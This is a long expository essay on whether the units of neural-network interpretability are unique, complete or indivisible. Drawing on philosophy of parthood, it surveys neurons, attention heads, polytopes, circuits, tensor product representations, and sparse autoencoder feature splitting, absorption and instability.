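Uniqueness must be qualified, because two lists of directions that differ only in order or scale are the same for most purposes. Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Its members may differ trivially, like two orderings of a list, or substantially, like two sets of axes for the same plane, one rotated from the other. More kinds of test can narrow the class, as a magnet can distinguish two iron filings that look and weigh the same when only one is magnetised.

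Being easy to interpret is not enough to make a set of units unique. Joshi and colleagues make this point about the features that sparse autoencoders find, and add that automated explanations can score well even on random structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the stronger claim that these features are not a unique decomposition, but it relies on Leask and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

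The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a precise notion of completeness from Simons. Applied to features, it says that a set of basic features forms a *base* if it meets two conditions. First, every feature has a basic feature as a part. Second, whenever one feature is not part of another, some basic feature is part of the first but not of the second, so different features always differ in their basic parts.

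The members of a base don't have to be simples. In Tarski's gunky line, the intervals whose endpoints are fractions form a base, although each can be divided further. Likewise, a dictionary could be complete without containing any indivisible entries. It could also contain only indivisible entries, and the same ones after every training run, yet leave much of what the network represents unexplained.

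## Which units have interpretability methods assumed, and where do they fail?

Testing whether a set of units is complete or indivisible requires first deciding what counts as a unit. Interpretability researchers have tried neurons, attention heads, directions, regions of activation space, dictionary entries and circuit nodes. Each choice has explained something about some network, but each relies on an assumption that only sometimes holds.

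### Neurons and attention heads

The oldest choice of unit, the individual neuron, comes from neuroscience. According to the neuron doctrine, which Horace Barlow restated for perception in 1972, the way to understand a brain is to find out what its individual neurons respond to. In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues listed some of the doctrine's successes, including the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. In work published in 2020, Chris Olah and others took the same approach to an image classifier, InceptionV1. They understood its curve-detecting neurons well enough to write replacements by hand that worked almost as well as the originals.

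Treating neurons as the units of a network assumes that each neuron responds to one kind of thing. Many don't, as we would expect from superposition. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* states that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions, and gives this as a reason for training a different kind of network, in which nearly all the weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that the neurons these networks use for simple tasks often do match natural concepts, but that making the weights sparser also makes the models less capable. So training can turn neurons into good units, but this leaves open how good they are in ordinary networks.

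Neurons may be better units than their reputation suggests. Modern language models are transformers, which alternate attention heads with small networks called MLPs that process each position in a text separately. An MLP applies a function to each of its neurons individually, then mixes the results to produce its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders used this mixed output, and it uses the neurons inside the MLP instead.

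Their main test used subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The researchers scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B for its effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the activation of each remaining neuron with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and removing just those neurons almost abolished it. The same number of sparse autoencoder latents did no better.

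Arora and colleagues also asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, but no change in the strength of the "state" group altered the model's top answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the strength of a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

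These results show that neurons are a practical unit for explaining some behaviour, but not that they are simples among features. The "Texas" group has two neurons and the "say a capital" group has four, so concepts do not match neurons one to one. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and they say a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

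An attention head is a larger unit. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head determines which earlier positions to take information from. Researchers often describe a head by its job. In 2023, Kevin Wang and others explained how a circuit of heads with different jobs lets GPT-2 Small, a small language model, predict who receives the drink in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

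But a head's job may be too general to explain any particular behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for components of Llama-3.2-3B that mattered for all six of their tasks, which ranged from addition to school science questions, and found three heads. One attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task, which might count as one job or as six. A single head may also be too small a unit, since some computations seem to be spread over several heads.

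### Directions and polytopes

If a concept involves many neurons, a direction in activation space is a more natural unit than a single neuron. Researchers who treat directions as units usually assume that lengthening a vector strengthens the concept it represents without changing which concept that is. Black and colleagues object that this cannot be true in general if the network contains functions like ReLU.

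Suppose a is the strength of an activation along some direction, and two neurons in the next layer output ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 3). The outputs are (2, 0) when a is 2 and (4, 1) when a is 4. Doubling the strength changes the direction of the output as well as its length, so later layers may treat it as a different feature. Something like this happened when Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, and the classifier labelled it a cheetah. Both animals are big cats, which suggests that the assumption that a direction represents the same feature at any strength is often roughly right.

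They proposed a unit that accounts for the effect of scale. A flat boundary separates the inputs that switch a ReLU neuron on from those that leave it off. Together, the boundaries of many neurons divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions called *polytopes*. All inputs in the same polytope switch on the same neurons, so the network applies the same linear formula, plus a constant, to all of them. In the example above, the formula is (a, 0) when a is between 0 and 3, and (a, a − 3) when a is above 3. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether one neuron is on, so they usually have similar formulas. On this view, a feature is a group of nearby polytopes that the network treats similarly.

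The evidence for this view is mixed. When the researchers grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups had a single theme, such as DNA sequences or a particular emotional state. Grouping the activations only by which neurons were on gave similar results. Boundaries were also slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But when an activation was scaled up, the classifier's answer often changed far from the origin, where there were few boundaries. If meaning changes where boundaries are dense, the answer should have changed mainly near the origin, where they were concentrated. Some directions also kept a single meaning across many polytopes, as the older view would have predicted.

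The larger difficulty is that polytopes don't divide into separate concepts. Forty neurons have about a trillion possible on-off patterns, and each additional neuron doubles that number. A complete list of polytopes and their formulas would give the network's output for every input, but it would not separate a car's redness from its being a car. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a way to turn polytopes into features that a person can understand independently of one another.

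Whether a polytope is divisible also depends on which layers one counts. Counting another layer's neurons adds boundaries, which may cut a polytope into smaller ones. The division stops once every layer is included. The smallest polytopes could be compared to extended simples, because each takes up a region and no part of that region has its own formula. However, there are far too many of these polytopes for them to explain anything.

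### Dictionary entries and circuits

People who use sparse autoencoders generally hope that each latent stands for one concept, and that changing the latent's strength will change the concept's role in the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested this with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic successes, including *steering* (setting a latent to an artificial strength to influence what the model writes). But the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. Nothing in the training limits how similar latents may be, so an autoencoder can learn several that each make sense but aren't clearly distinct.

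A *circuit* is a part of a network that produces some behaviour, and its nodes may be attention heads, whole MLP blocks, neurons or latents. Researchers often test a circuit by *ablating* it, for example by setting its nodes to zero, and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Joshi and colleagues note that such a test shows that the nodes affect the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour is located only in those nodes.

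Li and Subramani add two requirements for a circuit that describes how a model performs a task. Most of the same nodes should appear from example to example, and ablating the circuit should hurt performance on its task more than ablating another task's circuit does. They studied five models and six tasks. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the example's circuit as the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these example circuits.

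| Nodes | Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of the large nodes are consistent but hardly specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but inconsistent. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

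A few recurring neurons can matter a great deal even if most of the highly scored neurons change from one example to the next, so the low consistency of neurons is compatible with the success of 200 neurons in the grammar test. Li and Subramani found that ablating the recurring neurons usually did much more damage than ablating the same number of random ones.

The large nodes may lack specificity because of the network rather than the method. Of the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks, which may do general work that every task needs. But the choice of method also affects which nodes a circuit includes. The researchers scored nodes in two ways and compared the resulting circuits on a scale from 0 (no shared nodes) to 1 (identical circuits). The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task scored only 0.23, while one method's circuits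 for two different tasks scored 0.56. It would therefore be rash to assume that a circuit's boundaries mark real divisions in the network.

### What is a feature supposed to be?

Some of the disagreement about units comes from the word "feature". In theoretical work, the researcher often puts a list of features into artificial data and asks how a network stores them. In experiments, a feature is usually a property of the input whose representation in the network can be changed to produce a sensible change in behaviour. The most ambitious definition makes features the basic variables of the algorithm that the network implements, so finding them would be like recovering a programmer's variables from a compiled program.

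That definition works only if there is one such algorithm, and there may not be. For example, a network might classify photographs of chess pieces as "white king", "black king", "white queen" or "black queen". One explanation uses two variables, the colour and the type of piece. Another uses four, one for each answer. A third lists every photograph with its answer. All three can match the network's behaviour on every photograph it has processed, but they imply different simples. "White king" is a compound in the first explanation, at least by content, but basic in the second.

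Experiments can sometimes decide between the two explanations. If the network uses colour as a separate variable, a single change to its activations should turn a white king into a black king and a white queen into a black queen. But depending on how the network was trained, this might work imperfectly or only in some layers, and then neither explanation is entirely true. Even very small networks have been difficult to explain. Researchers who studied one trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, first explained a layer as multiplying sines and cosines. They later explained that it did so by approximating an integral, which added to the first explanation without making it false.

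One answer is that units can be useful without being unique. If the network treats all white kings in much the same way, someone testing it can check a few photographs of each of the four pieces instead of every photograph. This is a good reason to look for categories that a network treats uniformly, but defending them this way means giving up the claim that they are the network's basic parts.

### The strong feature hypothesis

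Networks represent some things as directions. In one well-known case, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept mentioning the bridge. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction stands for one thing a person could understand. If so, a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network, and a safety researcher could then hope to check the catalogue for anything dangerous.

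There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a computation can have intermediate steps that don't correspond to anything in the input or output. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times needs to keep count, but the count isn't a property of the text it is processing. Someone who tried to interpret the count by looking at the inputs that made it large would probably be baffled. Second, a direction's meaning may depend on where the network uses it. A latent might be most active on one narrow kind of text, yet the circuit that chooses a verb might use it as a general sign that the subject is plural.

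A deeper objection is that a system can know something without any component representing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*. Suppose a chess program moves its knight because it searched millions of continuations and the knight move came out best on average. The program represents the board and eventually the chosen move, but no component needs to represent *why* the move is good, because the reason lies in the search as a whole.

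Some knowledge has to be tacit. If using any knowledge required consulting a representation of it, a network would need a second representation to use the first, a third to use the second, and so on forever. Goals may be tacit too. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but presumably no part of it represents reproduction as a goal. When knowledge or a goal is tacit, there is no representation of it to search for smallest parts.

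Defenders of features can reply that the strong hypothesis combines two claims, that a network computes entirely with directions and that people can understand those directions. The first could be true even if people could not understand many of the directions. Existing methods have trouble distinguishing such a network from one that does not compute with directions at all. A critic can answer that a mechanism with a clear function but no useful description in terms of directions would be evidence against even the first claim. Whether researchers have found such a mechanism depends on how strictly one defines a feature. If curves, surfaces and whole computations can all be features, it is hard to see what would refute the hypothesis.

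Another reply is that we should expect directions in at least some places. If a layer combines several properties freely, and later layers must make a decision about each one, it is convenient to give each property its own direction. This makes the weak version of the hypothesis more plausible, but it is little evidence about knowledge that the network never has to combine or pass on. The most modest reply, and probably the best, is that sparse autoencoders can be useful for exploring a network even if the strong hypothesis is false, as long as nobody assumes that the features they find are everything the network has learned.

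### Constituents in a distributed representation

Well before language models, psychologists and computer scientists argued about whether a representation without separate components could have parts. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many neurons. Half of the neurons would then probably represent all of the items less accurately, rather than only half of the items.

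Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this is because the two thoughts have the same constituents in different arrangements. They objected that a network without such constituents would leave unexplained why the two abilities go together, while a network with them would be just another way of building a system that manipulates symbols.

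Adding feature vectors does not answer the objection. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) explain in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a sum has no order, so the vectors for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" have the same sum whichever animal does the chasing. A network needs some way to *bind* each item to its position.

Paul Smolensky proposed the *tensor product representation* in 1990. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as "dogs" and "cats", each paired with a *role*, such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has a vector. Multiplying every number in a filler's vector by every number in its role's vector binds the two and gives a grid of numbers. Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole structure.

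Take two fillers, A = (1, 2) and B = (2, 1), and two roles:

r₁ = (1, 1)/√2, r₂ = (1, −1)/√2

Binding A to r₁ and B to r₂ gives two grids, written here with a semicolon between the rows:

A in r₁: (1, 1; 2, 2)/√2

B in r₂: (2, −2; 1, −1)/√2

Their sum is

T = (3, −1; 3, 1)/√2

Every entry in T depends on both fillers. The 3 in the top row is 1 + 2, and the −1 is 1 − 2. No entry, row or column belongs to A alone. Yet multiplying T by a role vector returns that role's filler exactly:

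Tr₁ = ½(3 − 1, 3 + 1) = (1, 2) = A

Tr₂ = ½(3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (2, 1) = B

This works because the role vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so multiplying by r₁ keeps the vector in the first role and cancels the one in the second. Order also matters, since putting B in the first role and A in the second gives (3, 1; 3, −1)/√2, not T, whereas A + B is (3, 3) in either order.

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of composition, which bears on whether A and B are parts of T. In concatenative composition, the constituents are physically present in the whole, as the word "cats" is in the written sentence "dogs chase cats". Functional composition requires only reliable ways of building the whole from its constituents and recovering them again. T is composed functionally, since one can recover A from it without finding A anywhere in it.

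In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that constituents which are not really there cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain how a system behaves. The objection is serious, but the example suggests that "really there" is less clear than it sounds. If the roles had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first column of the grid would have been A and the second B. Whether the fillers occupy separate places therefore depends on the choice of axes, which need not affect what a network computes. The causal question is whether later layers respond to the first filler separately from the second, and researchers can test that.

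The example also raises the problem of uniqueness again. T is the sum of A in r₁ and B in r₂, but it is also the sum of (3, 3)/√2 in the role (1, 0) and (−1, 1)/√2 in the role (0, 1). Someone who had T but did not know the roles could not tell which fillers were used to build it. Being a filler is also not quite the same as being a part. In "dogs chase dogs", one filler occurs twice and can be recovered using either role, whereas ordinary parthood does not easily allow one thing to be a part of something twice.

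### Do trained networks use this structure?

Smolensky described how someone could build structure into vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether training produces the same structure on its own.

Their method starts with a guess about the roles. For a list of letters, the roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right or from both ends. The researchers then fit a formula to the network's vectors:

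W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here f₁⊗r₁ is the grid for the first filler and role, and W and b convert the sum of the grids into a vector of the right size. The researchers fit W, b and all the filler and role vectors so that the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's vectors. They then replace the network's vectors with these results and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

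The first tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the formula worked for all four types of network and all three tasks. The lowest average accuracy was 97.3%, and the others were above 99%. The formula failed when every letter had the same role, because it then kept no information about order. That same scheme worked for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. More roles did not guarantee success, since a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the scheme with 21 roles that counted from both ends.

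The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of each input, at every layer and position. When they used roles designed for the task, such as "adjective describing the object", average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points, with the largest drop in arithmetic.

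McCoy and colleagues also changed single constituents, which bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. So the constituents have effects of their own, even though each edit changes every number in the vectors involved.

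The researchers tested whether the networks simply have an unrelated vector for every pairing, such as one for "polite" with the subject and another for "polite" with the object, which the formula had memorised. They kept some pairings out of the fitting. For example, the formula might be fitted without C in third place, but with C in other places and other letters in third place. If the vectors were unrelated, the formula could match the omitted items to their places only by chance, which with three items would be right one time in six. It did much better than that in every case except arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b and the standard transformers that interleaved letters.

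This is strong evidence that trained networks can bind fillers to roles systematically, at least in tasks with an obvious structure. It is weaker evidence about which fillers and roles they use, because the researchers supplied the roles, and a rich set of roles can imitate a poorer one. For instance, roles based on position from both ends can do anything that roles based only on position from the left can do. The formula also assigns each word or letter a single vector from the start, so its success cannot show that "economists" is a simple, just as a successful theory of sentences doesn't show that words have no parts.

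The match is also imperfect, and McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that networks approximate symbolic structure without fully implementing it. In one experiment they trained a second network to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. For a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the second network reconstructed 71% of sentences correctly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the formula's approximations of those vectors. The formula seems to have removed noise from a structure that was only roughly present, which would mean that the constituents are real enough to use but not sharply bounded.

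Binding also makes it risky to infer the number of concepts from the number of directions. One of the list experiments had 300 possible nouns and 12 possible positions. Binding requires 312 vectors to represent them, but a dictionary with a separate entry for each pairing would need 3,600. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that sparse autoencoders sometimes find such pairings. They mention a small language model in which researchers found no latent for English prepositions in general, but found one for prepositions in scientific or statistical writing and another for prepositions in writing about poetry. Other pairings might be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find.

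A simpler kind of binding would cause a similar problem. Suppose a network represents an ordered pair by keeping the first item's vector unchanged, multiplying the second's by a fixed matrix, and adding the results. Each concept then has two directions, one for each position, and a sparse autoencoder would probably give it two latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. Neither latent would be part of the other, and every attempt to split them into smaller latents might fail, yet both would represent the same concept.

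## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders divide further?

A sparse autoencoder can represent one concept with two latents, or several concepts with a single latent, which might then divide into narrower ones. The easiest way to look for such divisions is to train the autoencoder again with a larger dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on a one-layer language model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one was active on base64, a code that writes computer data as strings like "aGVsbG8". A dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents. This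 is called *feature splitting*, where several narrower latents replace one broad latent as the dictionary grows.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that features split because a network has groups of similar features, whose directions lie close together because they have similar effects. A small dictionary has room for only one latent per group, which represents roughly the same features less precisely. In a larger dictionary, training can lower the error by giving members of the group separate latents. At least some of these distinctions affect the network's predictions. For example, two digits in a row usually form one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. The latent for digits accordingly makes digits a less likely continuation than the latent for letters does.

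Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal list of "true features", and splitting would then end. Their results are compatible with this, but also with splitting that continues as long as more latents are added. They also found that latents can merge as well as split as dictionary size changes, so the dictionaries do not form a neat tree. Here, one latent is part of another if its inputs are included in the other's, since the three narrower latents together seem to cover the inputs of the broad one. Splitting therefore shows that the broad latent is not a simple when parts are defined by inputs, but it gives little evidence about whether the latent has parts by content.

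Some splits leave gaps in what a latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents for the first letters of words in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with "L" and words starting with "l", which is ordinary, harmless splitting. Another had a latent for words starting with "S" that was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own latent. They call this *feature absorption*.

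The sparsity penalty explains this. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, with u for "starts with S" and v for "short". The word "short" always has both features, so its activation is u + v. Two separate latents can reconstruct this with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. Alternatively, the "short" latent can take the direction (u + v)/√2 and reconstruct the activation alone, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, whether the penalty depends on total strength or on the number of active latents. It also requires the "starts with S" latent to stay off for "short".

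Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. In Gemma, switching off the "short" latent badly hurt the model's ability to give the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had been carrying the missing first-letter information. Absorption became more common with larger dictionaries and greater sparsity.

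Judged by inputs, "short" is a proper part of "starts with S", but the inputs of the two latents no longer overlap. The general latent now covers only the other words that start with "S". Someone who inferred part relations from the dictionary would therefore miss this one.

The problem seems to be widespread. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activated a latent, and measured how often the latent was active on them. The average rate fell as dictionaries grew, for seven kinds of sparse autoencoder. Absorption is one likely cause. The study left out rare latents and those that needed a long context, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionaries, so the result may not hold for most of their latents. Still, it suggests that larger dictionaries not only divide concepts more finely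 but also have latents that miss a larger share of the cases they should cover.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary contains canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic. To test for completeness, they devised *stitching*, which moves latents from one dictionary into another. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

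Suppose we add one latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a *novel latent*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. This is a *reconstruction latent*, and we can use it only if we remove the latents it duplicates.

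Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut based on *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two directions of length 1, which is 1 if the directions are the same. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding all the novel latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one reduced the error by almost 10%. One of these novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure".

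The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but judging whether the largest was too requires extrapolation. The error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, and each doubling reduced it by less than the one before. The error may be approaching a limit, though not necessarily zero.

Stitching does not directly test whether one latent is part of another, because similarity, unlike proper parthood, is symmetric. But some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they might be combinations of those latents.

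### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask and colleagues illustrate why this might happen with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

As with "short", the total strength falls from 2 to about 1.41 if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, and the reconstruction is perfect with either six latents or nine. Since the loss does not penalise extra latents, training favours the nine whenever the autoencoder has enough latents, even if colour and shape are independent and the network itself has only six features.

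"Blue square" is a proper part of both "blue" and "square" if we compare the inputs each feature covers, because every blue square is both blue and square. If we compare their content instead, "blue" and "square" are proper parts of "blue square". Enlarging a dictionary can therefore bring its latents closer to simples in terms of inputs while moving them further from simples in terms of content.

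Combinations leave a trace in the geometry, however. If each of the nine directions is a colour plus a shape, then

"blue square" + "red circle" = "blue circle" + "red square"

Nine unrelated directions would not satisfy this equation. The nine latents share components, so a second dictionary with only six entries could reconstruct them all.

To look for components that latents share, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-autoencoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another autoencoder's latents. They gave it the 49,152 directions from one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It learned a dictionary of 2,304 *meta-latents*, about four of which were active for each latent. The meta-latents explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

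The "Einstein" latent had meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for rugby had meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with "R". The researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents; chance would be 20%.

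### Does this show that the latents have parts?

Leask and colleagues conclude that latents are often not atomic. This result depends partly on the size of the meta-dictionary. With 49,152 entries, a meta-autoencoder could copy each latent into its own entry without error, and every latent would appear atomic. With 2,304 entries for the same 49,152 latents, it has to find directions it can reuse. This works only if the latents have something in common, so the size of the meta-dictionary does not by itself guarantee the result.

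Leask and colleagues don't report whether random directions would decompose as well, but a rough estimate is possible. In the 768-dimensional layer they studied, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of the variance of another random direction. Fitting the 2,304 directions to the data would raise that figure, but probably not above 20%, because there would be more than 21 unrelated directions to explain for each one fitted. The reported 55% therefore reflects some real structure in the dictionary.

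It is harder to tell whether that structure consists of parts. Suppose the latents for various German physicists cluster together, each 42 degrees from the group's average direction. A single meta-latent pointing in that direction would explain 55% of each latent, because cos² 42° is about 0.55. This would be true even if the network had no separate feature for German physicists and just represented similar people in similar ways. A better control would use artificial directions that cluster as the real ones do but were not built from shared ingredients. One could also check whether real latents satisfy equations like the one for blue squares.

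Some evidence suggests that the meta-latents are more than an artefact of the meta-autoencoder. Many of them closely resemble latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 entries, and replacing them with those latents makes the reconstruction only slightly worse. But a small ordinary dictionary also has limited capacity, so it too will tend to contain directions that summarise a group of features.

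The unexplained 45% doesn't prevent a latent from having parts. If "scientist" really is a part of "Einstein", then "Einstein" has a proper part whatever the rest of it consists of. Supplementation even requires a remainder, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. But the unexplained 45% does rule out the claim that the latents are nothing but combinations of these meta-latents. The figure is also an average, so some latents might decompose almost completely and others hardly at all.

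The descriptions give another reason for caution. A part of a concept's content should be a condition that everything under the concept meets. "Scientist" meets this requirement for Einstein. But the latent for the Android operating system had a meta-latent for Californian cities, and Android is not a city, so some meta-latents evidently represent associations instead of parts. The multiple-choice test cannot distinguish the two, because the four wrong answers were random latents and a loose connection in subject was enough to identify the right one.

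The meta-autoencoder result comes from one layer of GPT-2 Small, since the researchers used Gemma only for stitching. There is good evidence that many latents in that dictionary share structure, and fairly good evidence that some are compounds by content. This evidence does not show that every latent is a compound or that the meta-latents are atomic.

If training produces compounds, perhaps a different loss could prevent them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a dictionary and a meta-dictionary together and penalised each latent by

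exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

Here d is the latent's direction, d̂ is the meta-autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and σ sets how close the two must be for the penalty to be large. The penalty is near 1 if the meta-autoencoder can rebuild the latent and near 0 if it cannot. On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced a measure of correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%. The average score for how well explanations fitted latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction error also rose by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, the correlations increased.

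These gains are modest. An ordinary dictionary had a single latent for the word "too", while the new one had a latent for "too" meaning "excessively" and another for "too" meaning "also". This division by inputs is somewhat unexpected, because the penalty concerns ingredients. The explanation of the original latent scored 0.727 and those of its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174, so dividing it did not give two clearer units. The penalty makes latents harder to rebuild from one particular small dictionary, but it does not make them indivisible.

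### Do the same latents come back?

Canonical units must also be unique, which one can test without dividing any features. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If there is only one correct list of features, changing the seed should not change the list much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 latents, on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched latents between the two to maximize similarity, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of latents were shared in Pythia, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had about 131,000 latents. Some of the unshared latents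 were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a match. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries. It was also greater for autoencoders that use ReLU and penalise total strength than for the *TopK* design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

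Low overlap does not show that latents are divisible. If a network had 437,000 indivisible features and each autoencoder found a random 131,000 of them, two autoencoders would share about 30% of their latents. But larger dictionaries should then overlap more, because each would contain more of the full list, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. The explanation could still work if every autoencoder found the common features and added rare ones at random.

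EleutherAI, where Paulo and Belrose did the work, suggests another explanation on its blog. If several ways of absorbing features give similar losses, different seeds may lead to different ones. But Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because longer training increases overlap even though it also increases absorption.

The fullest study of the question is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. These unstable latents were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents.

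The unstable latents differed from run to run but lay in much the same subspace, which had fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 more lying in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As in the earlier problem of the plane and its lines, the same plane is divided along different lines in each run. A concept that varies along a curve might have the same effect. The researchers do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

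Stability does not prove indivisibility either, because a method can return the same compounds every time. With a ReLU autoencoder, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the reconstruction was worse. Stability is more useful for detecting units that do not come from training the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, yet automatic explanations of the latents could still score well.

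### Atomic for the purposes of an explanation

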